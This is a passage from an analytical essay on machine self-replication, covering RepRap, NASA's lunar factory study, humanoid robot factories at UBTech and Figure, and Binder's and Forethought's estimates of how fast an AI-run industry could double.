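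Repair is harder to automate than routine assembly because breakdowns vary, so O'Neill's workshops kept a human repairman in their plans. The lack of capable robots and software is therefore an obstacle to a fully autonomous factory.

RepRap shows that better control alone would not make self-replication complete. A RepRap's owner has human dexterity and intelligence, can order tools and look up instructions, and repairs the machine when it breaks. Even with that help, the Darwin and Mendel models could make only half of their own parts, by the project's own count. Better control could replace the owner's work, but a machine that prints plastic still could not make motors.

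### Why buying parts is cheaper

Most RepRap owners could have made more of the machine's parts themselves by buying a lathe, learning to wind motors and spending months on the work. They bought the parts instead because specialised factories made them more cheaply. Physical self-replication has stayed partial much more because of this cost difference than because of any one technical obstacle.

The more products a factory makes, the less its building and equipment add to the cost of each one. If a $10 billion chip factory makes a billion chips, they add $10 per chip. If a replicator built the same factory to make only the 10,000 chips it needed, they would add $1 million per chip. A smaller chip factory might be cheaper, but it would still need most of the same production steps.

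Ordinary metal parts show the effect on a smaller scale. NASA's team chose plaster casting for its lunar factory because it can make almost any shape. According to the team, die casting, which forces metal into a permanent mould, usually becomes cheaper for runs of more than about 1,000 parts, or 2,000 if they are especially complicated. The factory would need on average about 1,000 of each kind of part to make one copy of itself. A supplier on Earth that made 100,000 of the same part could use a faster process and charge less.

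Many designers, including O'Neill, have therefore chosen partial closure. In 1996 the computer scientist Raj Reddy suggested that a useful goal for Mars would be a small set of machine tools that could make, say, 80% of a factory's parts. Goudswaard and colleagues recommend that a machine make only the parts that people can't easily get nearby, from materials that they can. What the machine should make then depends on where it is. There is no point in adding a milling tool where wood is expensive, or in making screws near a hardware shop.

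The cost argument against full self-replication is weaker far from Earth, where a screw may cost thousands of dollars to deliver, so the most ambitious designs are for space. But nobody yet has a large enough project there to justify paying for the equipment. People could develop it more easily on Earth, but they have less reason to because they can buy the parts.

### Would more money have solved the problem?

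Some results may be missing because nobody paid for the experiments. NASA turned down the lunar team's plan, and no agency is known to have funded the demonstration it proposed. In the plan's third phase, a robot would have made its own parts from supplied bars and sheets of metal. Bristol's students achieved a lot with £600 a year, so a well-funded laboratory could probably have gone further.

Lack of money explains the most difficult gaps less convincingly. The parts appendix reports that in 1977 the Japanese government began a seven-year programme to develop a nearly unmanned factory. The programme was worth about $57 million, slightly more than the highest estimate for NASA's demonstration, and an earlier study for it had named "self-reproduction" as an eventual aim. Metzger and colleagues say that the technology development NASA's team recommended has in effect taken place since then,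 mostly with commercial funding. Chip makers have spent far more on a single factory than any replication project has asked for.

Companies have paid for better robots, machine tools and chips because they could sell the results. They had little reason to pay for a system that makes all of these for itself inefficiently. O'Neill's institute approved a search for self-replicating systems but found no proposal that met its criteria, so funding wasn't the only thing missing. More funding would probably have produced better demonstrations, but few people offered it, partly because self-sufficiency brought a low return.

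### How a bacterium avoids the problem

A bacterium needs far fewer kinds of input. Its ribosomes join about 20 kinds of amino acid into chains, most of which fold into a working shape, some with help from other proteins. The same process makes enzymes, pumps, motors and the ribosomes' own proteins. To make a newly evolved protein, a cell needs another stretch of DNA but usually no new machine. The bacterium's k in the formula for filling gaps is therefore very low.

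Folding also removes much of the need for precision tools. Atoms of the same element behave alike and form bonds of nearly fixed lengths, so two chains with the same sequence usually fold to the same shape without the cell having to measure them. Random motion brings molecules together, and their shapes and charges largely determine which ones stick. Ellery adds that a cell, like an automated factory, controls its surroundings to prevent surprises.

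A bacterium also does many jobs at once. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) points out that von Neumann kept his kinematic machine simple by having it do one job after another. A bacterium has thousands of ribosomes working in parallel, so it can build a complicated copy of itself quickly even though each ribosome is slow.

The comparison with bacteria has limits. A bacterium also needs vitamins of a kind, inputs it can't make itself, such as water, trace metals and a source of energy, and many species rely on other organisms for some of their nutrients. Living things control errors partly through competition, which removes defective copies. A population of billions can survive those losses, but a lunar base with one 100-ton factory can't. A bacterium's small set of parts is also enough only because it builds just what those parts can form in water, which doesn't include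 steel beams or solar panels.

Engineers can copy the idea of using a few standard parts. Goudswaard and colleagues mention building from small blocks that fit together in fixed positions, so that the finished object can be more accurate than the machine that placed them. MIT's inchworm robots work with blocks of this kind. But their modules contain motors and circuits, and engineers have no equivalent of the ribosome to make them.

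### The replicator that already exists

The human economy as a whole does make all of its own machines. Mines supply ore to steelworks, steelworks supply machine-tool makers, and the machine-tool makers supply the mines, the steelworks and one another. When NASA's team asked whether a set of machines could produce every part it contained, it answered that the human economy clearly does. The economy includes both chip factories and the companies that build their equipment. At this scale, the missing 4% is also made within the system.

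The economy replicates by unit growth. Its factories can together build more of every kind of factory, although no steelworks produces another steelworks by itself. Metzger and colleagues wanted their lunar industry to grow in the same way, with specialised sites that trade with one another. They didn't call it a self-replicator because they reserved that word for a self-contained set of machines that builds another complete set somewhere else. Under the broader definition of unit growth, both their industry and the existing economy count as self-replicating.

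This network avoids the inefficiency of small-scale self-sufficiency, because one chip factory can serve thousands of other factories and each supplier can make enough of one product to justify specialised equipment. But a seed containing one of every essential kind of factory might weigh far more than 100 tons, and nobody has worked out how much smaller than the present economy it could be.

The economy also relies on people to design, install, run and repair the machines and carry parts between them. If these people count as outside helpers, the economy is an assisted replicator like RepRap. Counting them as part of the system brings it much closer to full closure, but then it has to raise, feed, house and train more people as well as build more machines.

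## Could AI-run robots replace the human part of replication?

The world economy makes everything it needs except its workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that AI could remove this exception. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He says current systems aren't close to it, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

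### Workers as the missing input

The argument has five steps:

1. Industry as a whole already makes all of its own equipment, from machine tools to chip factories.
2. The one input it can't manufacture is workers, so extra factories are of little use without extra people to run them.
3. An AI that could do every job people do remotely could also control machines.
4. Those machines are ordinary products. A humanoid robot contains metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, much as a car does.
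5. An industry with such an AI could therefore make its own workers along with everything else, and copy itself as a whole.

The conclusion is about unit growth. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also expect robots to replicate this way in their research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). Most of the robots need not look like people. Binder expects arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. He leaves out doctors, lawyers and babysitters because an industry can copy itself without automating their work. If the argument is right, industry could replicate from raw materials with no human help.

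The first step holds for today's economy. To support the second, Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. He attributes this to the shortage of workers, but that is only part of the explanation. People also produce things in order to consume them, and would still do so if robots were plentiful. The narrower claim, that a new factory adds little if nobody can staff it, is sound.

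The fourth step depends on price. Forethought put the cost of a humanoid in 2025 at about $30,000 to $150,000. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. He gives an example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour:

$30,000 ÷ $30 an hour = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks

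The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing that controls the robot, and it assumes that the robot does as much in an hour as a person. At half that speed, the robot would take 12 weeks to pay for itself, which is still very fast for factory equipment. But a robot that can't do the job at all never pays for itself, however cheap it is, so the argument depends mostly on the third step.

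### How far remote control supports the argument

Binder argues that robots have adequate hardware but lack good control, because machines already do skilled work when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. People have also built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robotic instruments. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so people had to program every movement in advance.

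These examples show that existing hardware is good enough for some difficult jobs, but they are weaker evidence about factory work as a whole. As Binder says, remote control was worth the expense only where a person could not be present. One likely reason is that a remote operator costs as much as a worker on the spot and often works more slowly. A cheap AI operator would make slow work more acceptable, so this history doesn't count against Binder's argument, but it doesn't show how slow the work would be.

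A direct test would be to have skilled people build and repair a robot entirely by remote control, using other robots, and to compare their time and errors with those of people working at a bench. The operators would stand in for AGI, so any job they could not do would point to a fault in the hardware, sensors or workplace layout that better AI alone would not fix.

Binder also has to show that an AI good at office work would be good at controlling a body. He argues that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. Robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

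Part of this is true by definition, because an AI that could learn any new job as a skilled employee does would presumably learn to run a robot. But a robot that strips the thread of a screw can't undo the mistake as an animator could. So far, ability at desk work also hasn't automatically carried over to factory work. Binder begins his essay with AI systems that produce original mathematical proofs and write most of the code at leading AI companies, while the humanoids working in factories mostly load and carry things.

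Forethought expects physical work to be automated later, for similar reasons. Physical work covers a wider range of tasks than a field such as AI research, data about it are expensive to collect, and the real world has complications that are absent in software.

### AI-directed human labour

Forethought therefore expects a stage in which AI does the thinking and people still do the physical work. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise them. It would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. This stage could begin sooner because it doesn't need better robots.

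Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs |
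| Together | about 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

The result is sensitive to each factor. Estimates from the studies behind the second row range from 1.7 to 3.7. If the manual workforce doubles, the total is about five with the lowest figures for workers and firms and about 15 with the highest. Doubling that workforce would require as many people to leave other jobs as already do manual work.

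Multiplying the factors could also count the same gain twice, since a firm may be productive partly because it employs good workers. Top firms often have better equipment too, which advice can't provide. Forethought tried to allow for this by assuming a smaller improvement for firms than the data would permit.

Doubling the number of workers will not double steel output unless they have enough furnaces. Existing factories could run extra shifts, but further growth would require building more factories. Forethought calls its note rough, and the tenfold figure is better read as an optimistic estimate of the spare capacity in today's industry than as a forecast.

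Even a tenfold gain would not make industry self-replicating, because the number of people would still limit it. The gain matters because a more productive human workforce could build the first large generation of robots. Binder likewise thinks that factories might employ more people during the robot boom.

### The robots in use now

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The number had more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China.

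Some of the new robots only replaced old ones. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) gives the IFR's figures more precisely, with 603,000 installations and almost 5.1 million robots in use. A 9% rise to 5.1 million is an increase of about 420,000, so the other 180,000 or so, about 30% of the year's installations, replaced robots that left service.

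Chinese statistics suggest faster growth. China's statistics bureau counted 635,056 industrial robots made between January and July 2026, up 28.5% from a year earlier, according to *Trung Quốc biến robot trở thành công nhân trong nhà máy*, a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Kiến Thức. That is nearly as many as the 655,000 the IFR expects to be installed worldwide in all of 2026, so the bureau probably counts more kinds of machine than the IFR does.

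Robots are also becoming more common outside manufacturing. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the IFR (2026). Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

The IFR forecasts 806,000 industrial robot installations in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year after 2026. This is steady growth in an established industry, with no sign yet of robots multiplying by their own labour. The forecast doesn't refute Binder, whose argument assumes an AI that nobody has built.

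### Factories where robots make robots

Robots have helped to make robots since Fanuc's plant of the early 1980s. The recent claims are about humanoids.

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou, in southern China. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 robots a year and says that one can leave the line every ten minutes. These are design targets. They also fit together only if the line runs for part of the time:

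10,000 robots × 10 minutes ≈ 1,667 hours a year

That is about 208 eight-hour days, close to one person's working year. Running around the clock at the same pace, the factory would make more than 52,000 robots a year. Actual output will depend on demand and cost, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*.

UBTech describes the plant's method as "robots build robots". According to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, UBTech's wheeled Cruzr robots load, unload and sort materials and carry them between stations, but no humanoid assembles another from start to finish. Specialised machines, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precise assembly. The arms help workers tighten the more than 2,000 screws in each humanoid. The finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests.

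The factory is an assisted replicator in two ways, since it depends on other companies for components and on people for assembly. Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi* quotes an interview in which Pang Jianxin, a UBTech vice-president, called mass production inseparable from China's supply chain. UBTech's robots supply only some of the labour in the factory.

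In *BotQ*, the 2025 announcement of its new factory, the Californian company Figure made a more specific promise that its humanoids would help build other humanoids "this year" by assembling key components and carrying materials between stations. The factory would be able to make up to 12,000 robots a year. Figure had chosen ordinary automation for a few jobs, such as greasing gearboxes and testing battery cells. It planned to assemble its own actuators (the units that move the joints), hands and batteries, and to buy many individual parts from outside suppliers.

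El Español's *Estados Unidos marca las normas* (2026) dates Figure's published results to late April 2026. The company had delivered more than 350 of its third model, Figure 03, and had raised its production rate from one a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At one an hour, 350 robots would take about 15 days of continuous work, so the factory can't have kept up that rate for long. A full year at that rate would produce 8,760 robots, which is short of 12,000.

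Figure said that just over 80% of its robots passed at the end of the line on the first attempt, so up to one in five needed more work. It described more than 150 workstations and hundreds of suppliers but did not mention humanoids building humanoids. The promise for 2025 therefore remains unconfirmed, although Figure did report a real increase in output. El Español wrote that the 350 robots had gone to customers, but Figure listed its own research groups, data collection and housework trials among their uses, along with commercial work.

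### A humanoid on a car assembly line

The fullest record of a humanoid doing real factory work comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02, the previous model, worked in 2025. It took over a job normally done by a human worker, moving sheet-metal parts from a rack to a fixture for industrial robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that it worked more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 parts, about three per car.

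Figure set three requirements:

- The robot had to complete each cycle of three parts in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
- It had to load all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles.
- Nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift.

Figure published these targets but not the success rates it achieved. At the target speed of three parts every 84 seconds, the robots would have loaded about 161,000 parts in 1,250 hours. By Figure's totals, they loaded a little over 90,000, or 56% of that. They may have been slow, or they may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, so the totals don't show how well they worked.

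A robot could fail four times in a ten-hour shift and still meet the 99% success target, because the shift contains about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. To meet the third target as well, it would have to correct each of those failures itself.

Figure had publicly claimed more than its robots were doing. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, its chief executive, spoke of a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until sometime in March a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours. After that, a single robot did the same limited job during live production. Assembly Magazine (2025) later reported that the whole pilot used two robots.

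BMW still judged the experiment worth continuing. It confirmed that the robot had supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, and it has since brought in Figure 03 for a harder task. The new robot picks parts that may have shifted or turned in their containers, puts them in the right slots for the assembly line, and pulls the loaded cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a first demonstration and gives no success rate. The new task is more variable than the earlier fixed one, which is progress, but in both the robot only moves parts that somebody else has made.

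### Dexterity and the last few tasks

Critics of the argument can point out that people still help to tighten the 2,000 screws in a UBTech robot. Binder replies that robot hands don't have to match human ones. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories also need dexterity partly because engineers designed them for human hands. If somebody can fix a screwdriver to a robot arm, the robot doesn't have to grip it.

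The prosthesis shows what intelligence can do with a poor gripper, but not how quickly a robot could do delicate work. Redesigning the workplace is a stronger reply, because manufacturers already do it. Figure reduced the number of parts in its robot and replaced slow machining with moulding and casting, which cut the time to make some parts from over a week to under 20 seconds. But such changes need new tools and moulds, which an industry that copies itself also has to make.

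Some tasks might resist automation even so. Binder argues that they would delay the process less than one might expect, because people freed from every other job could do them. If a share s of present work still needs people, output can grow by this factor before it needs more workers:

maximum growth = 1 ÷ s

The remaining human work acts like a vitamin, an input that a self-replicating system needs but cannot make. If only one task in 20 still needs people and all workers move to it, output can grow 20-fold before human labour limits it, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. This assumes that the tasks take equal amounts of labour and that anyone can learn them. If only a few thousand experienced toolmakers can do the last tasks, retrained office workers will not help much at first, and growth will stall much earlier.

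### Reliability and repair

Small error rates matter more in assembly than in most office work, because one robot requires thousands of operations. Suppose a machine tightens 2,000 screws and succeeds with each one 99.9% of the time. The chance that it finishes without a single failure is:

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

At 99.99% the chance rises to 82%. The usual solution is to catch mistakes and try again, as human factories do. Figure has more than 50 inspection points on its line and puts each robot through over 80 tests. Its software also lets a robot recover from minor faults or keep working at reduced performance. The important number is therefore how many errors damage the product or escape inspection, which neither UBTech nor Figure has published. AGI would help because working out why a robot failed its final test mostly requires reasoning.

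Repair raises a similar problem after the robots start work. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part because it had to fit three directions of movement, wiring and electronics into a tight, hot space. As its fleet grew, Figure had to set up a repair service and recall procedures. It retired Figure 02 soon after the pilot, when the next model was ready. The two robots had worked about 1,250 hours between them, not much more than the 1,000 hours that Binder's single $30,000 robot would need to pay for itself at a human pace.

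The reply is that engineers learn from failures what to change. Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next model. Running more robots for longer also exposed faults that had not shown up in a small fleet. Industrial robots already last long enough to be worth buying, though most stay in one place and repeat a narrow set of movements. Binder's calculation includes replacing worn-out equipment in what the economy must produce, so wear would slow replication without preventing it. But the robots must also be able to do the repairs, and BMW and Figure have published no example of one humanoid repairing another.

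### The shortage of training data

Language models learned from the enormous amount of text people had already written. Nobody has a comparable record of the forces and movements involved in fitting a bearing, and collecting one takes robots, operators and time.

Companies are trying to get around this by recording people operating robots remotely. Figure expects every robot it deploys to supply more data, and it also trains robots in simulation. In its April 2026 report, Figure said that a controller trained entirely on simulated terrain could climb real stairs without further training. This is encouraging for walking, but factory work often involves bent cables, sticky seals and jammed screws, which are harder to model than rigid stairs.

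AI-directed human labour could supply some of the missing training data. If millions of workers wore cameras while an AI advised them, the recordings would show how people do physical jobs and deal with problems. Cameras don't record how hard a worker presses, so robots would still have to learn part of each job by touch. An AGI might also need far fewer examples than present systems, as a human apprentice does. That would fully answer the objection, but it assumes that an AGI could learn from so few examples.

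Of the four objections, the lack of data is the one better AI seems most likely to overcome. Reliability and repair depend more on hardware, which improves only as fast as engineers can build, test and rebuild it.

### Which obstacles AI would remove

Earlier replicators fell short for several different reasons, and AI would help with some much more than others:

| Obstacle | What capable AI could do | What would remain |
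|---|---|---|
| Assembling loose or disordered parts | Control robots that adjust to what they see | Grippers, sensors and tools to make |
| Supervising and repairing machines | Replace operators and diagnose faults | Spare parts |
| Planning the factory | List the parts and look for ways to make them | A working process for every part |
| Making motors, bearings and chips | Run the factories that make them | The factories and their suppliers |
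| Keeping parts accurate | Inspect, measure and correct | Precise instruments to copy |
| High cost of making a few of everything | Cut the cost of labour | Expensive equipment that stands idle |
| Scarce elements | Find substitutes | Ore to dig and refine |

Overcoming the obstacles in the first three rows mainly takes thought and skilled attention. For example, AI could cheaply compile the complete parts list that NASA's team never attempted. Overcoming the others also takes equipment or materials, as with RepRap's motors.

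AI would therefore help most in an economy that already has mines, chip factories and toolmakers, because people are the main thing left to replace there. It would help much less in a small, self-contained factory. With AGI, O'Neill's partly self-replicating lunar factory would no longer need more human operators as it grew, but each new section would still need parts from Earth.

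## How fast could an automated industry double?

If AI and robots could do every job in industry, its growth rate would depend on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. Binder and Forethought both estimate that such an industry could double in about a year. They assume robots can do the work and estimate how quickly mines, power stations and factories could produce more of themselves.

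### Input-output tables

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. They list what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium, and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. In 1945 he used them to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners took up the method because they wanted to know how fast industry could rearm.

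The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the results into tables. This takes so long that the latest detailed tables cover 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. A growth calculation needs both sets because a steelworks needs ore, which it uses up, as well as a furnace, which it can keep using.

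### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann worked on growing economies as well as self-copying automata. He found a way to calculate how fast an economy could expand if it put all its output back into production. An invented economy with only two products shows how the calculation works:

- Making one machine a year ties up 1.5 machines and uses 0.4 units of material.
- Making one unit of material a year ties up 2 machines.

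To produce one new machine a year, the economy needs 1.5 machines to build it and another 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to supply the material, or 2.3 in all. If every new machine starts work at once:

growth rate = 1 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 43% a year

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.6 years

If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth falls to 33% and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years.

The economy can grow this fast only with the right mix of machines. Out of every 100, about 65 must build machines and 35 must produce material. If 90 build machines and only 10 produce material, those 10 supply five units a year, enough for 12.5 new machines, although the other 90 could build 60. The economy would first have to put more machines into producing material. Once the mix is right, both industries grow at the same rate, so the mix stays the same. Economists call this balanced growth.

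The same condition applies to hundreds of industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. Ax is the part used up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, guarantees a single maximum growth rate and a mix of industries that can sustain it.

### Binder's estimate

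Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His method, explained in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), uses the 2017 US tables and includes the 398 of their 402 industries that he can match to a product. He assumes no new technology beyond what it takes to replace workers. In his calculation, a robot body costs $30,000, and a computer server, with its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers.

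| Assumptions | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as much as it is now | 61% | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing at full cost, dearer mining, construction delays, emergency hours | 59% | 1.2 years |
| The same, with every plant running non-stop | 95% | 9 months |
| Emergency hours, with part of the output consumed | 32% | 2.2 years |
| Non-stop running, with part of the output consumed | 57% | 1.2 years |

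"Emergency hours" means the output that manufacturers say they could reach in an emergency. Binder expects robots to run factories for more hours than that output would require, but not quite non-stop, since machines still need cooling and maintenance.

Construction delays slow growth because unfinished equipment produces nothing. If each new machine in the two-product economy waited a year before starting work, the growth rate would have to satisfy:

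g = 0.43 × e^(−g)

This gives growth of 32% a year, and a doubling time of 2.2 years instead of 1.6. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In his essay, Binder says the economy would double in well under two years even with delays included.

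He also calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services people receive. Halving reinvestment roughly halves the growth rate, so the same economy would double in about ten months at full reinvestment. If doubling instead took 1.2 years at full reinvestment, it would take about 2.4 years at half.

The essay goes too far in claiming that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, cost increases on that scale lengthen the doubling time to just over two years if equipment is used as it is now. Computing is especially hard to price. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the estimate's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. He accepts that growth could slow greatly if computing were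 1,000 times more expensive, but he expects the cost to fall quickly.

The result doesn't seem specific to the United States. Binder repeated the calculation with coarser tables for 18 wealthy countries and found similar rates, after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.

### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought starts by comparing the value of factories with the value they add each year. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, a group of such factories could reproduce itself in a year. Forethought cites BEA data showing that US manufacturing had $5.4 billion of physical capital and added $2.6 billion of value in 2022.

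These figures should almost certainly be in trillions. From BEA records, Binder puts the private equipment and buildings of US industry as a whole at about $27 trillion, and $5.4 billion would be only a five-thousandth of that. The error doesn't affect the ratio:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This division assumes new equipment sits idle until the whole stock has doubled. If it starts work immediately, the doubling time is 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.5 years.

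Forethought lowers its figure of about two years to "roughly 1 year or less". It thinks that running factories day and night would more than offset the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four. The data support a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.1 years, and anything shorter depends mostly on a guess about how well AI would run a factory. The ratio also covers only manufacturing, while an expanding industry needs power stations, which require a lot of capital.

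The other estimate starts with an imaginary humanoid robot that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in:

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

Forethought's summary table has this fraction upside down, though the calculation in the text is right.

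A five-month doubling time is too short because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose manufacturers normally spread that cost over ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, they would have to recover it in one year, which makes this part of the price ten times as large. Building factories faster also costs more. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would replace the office workers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. The same correction applies to Binder's robot that pays for itself in six weeks.

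Forethought has less confidence in this method, and its concluding summary gives a longer doubling time, "on the order of a few years". Its agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of capital and added value, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work.

### Better methods and faster growth

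Binder's one-year figure assumes that robots would use production methods designed for people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he relaxes this assumption and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He considers four changes:

- Factories no longer need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs.
- AI brings ordinary factories closer to the productivity of the best ones.
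- Manufacturers build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year and grows a billion-fold in that time.
- Factories use more labour and less equipment, because robot labour would cost about 8% of today's wages.

Removing offices and other facilities for people is the safest assumption, and by itself gives a doubling time of about nine months. All four changes together give about six and a half months. The figure for labour is much less certain, because Binder has to apply studies of small wage changes to a twelvefold fall in cost.

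Binder also uses American input-output tables going back to 1947. With free labour, the older economy could have grown more than twice as fast as today's, because manufacturers have since replaced workers with large amounts of machinery. A steel mill from 1947 might therefore suit a robot economy better than a modern mill. Combining the best methods from each period with the other changes gives a doubling time of about four and a half to five months. But only 97 of the 398 industries make products that he could compare across the decades.

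Forethought expects growth to accelerate because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Studies it cites suggest that production has to double about three times to halve costs across the economy as a whole, and between one and ten times in most industries. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Forethought thinks this would take between one and five doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on:

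3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

This formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so something must slow their growth before then. Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists infinite output in a finite time as one objection to models of explosive growth.

Forethought uses animal populations to estimate an eventual limit on how fast automated industry could double. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that machines able to rebuild an economy might also double in days or weeks. In the comments on Forethought's post, one of its authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term for this estimate. The true limit could be faster if engineers improve on evolution, or slower if machines as simple as fruit flies can't rebuild an economy. The comparison also leaves out the animals' surroundings.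 Rats rely on other organisms to produce their food, and they can reproduce without building the chip factories that an automated industry would need.

Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, each using as much energy as a human body. Reaching that number from its starting point of 100,000 humanoids would take about 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every three of these, the doubling time would fall from a year to about nine hours. Forethought acknowledges that one kind of equipment could hold back all the others if it improved more slowly.

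### What the tables can hide

The tables record dollars, while a factory needs tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. This need not affect the result. In the two-product economy, suppose a machine costs $10,000 and a unit of material costs $2,000. A dollar's worth of machines then uses 8 cents' worth of material, and making a dollar's worth of material a year ties up $10 worth of machines:

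1.5 + 0.08 × 10 = 2.3

The answer is the same as before because the prices cancel out, but they may not cancel when one entry covers several different products. Binder has 398 industries, but his figures for how much equipment each one needs come from only about 70 broader groups. A chip factory therefore gets the same ratio of equipment to output as the rest of electronics manufacturing, even if it needs much more equipment.

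A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspected that advanced chips would limit growth, since they depend on a complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs and that manufacturers could start building more chip factories earlier. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and he accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Because chips are essential, they could limit growth even if they make up a small share of total cost.

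The calculation also ignores trade, treating imported machines as though American industry could make them with its present methods. American companies would first have to learn how to make the most specialised equipment, including the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### A slow start

The present economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, like the two-product economy with too few machines producing material. Today's industries make plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and not enough of the machine tools needed to build robots.

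Binder modelled the change with a simpler, 71-industry version of the tables. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand, so it would take about four years to double, then two more years to double again. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

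The first robot factories would also be a tiny part of the economy. If they made up 0.1% of industry and doubled every year using only their own output, they would take ten years to match the size of industry today. Outside investment would shorten that time. The one-year figure therefore describes an economy that has already reorganised for growth, and four years is a better estimate for the first doubling.

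### The fastest expansions so far

Some products have spread quickly without self-replicating factories. Forethought says that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, while the most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, or 32-fold in a decade, while doubling every year would mean growing 1,024-fold in a decade.

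Solar power shows how fast companies can expand production of one product when demand is strong. But panel makers could buy glass, aluminium, electricity and machinery from an economy far larger than their own industry. A whole industry that doubled every year would have to expand all of those suppliers at the same rate, so the growth of solar is much weaker evidence that mines and the electricity grid could double every year.

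### Energy and minerals

Binder doesn't expect a shortage of minerals to stop growth. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and mining makes up only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing the economy.

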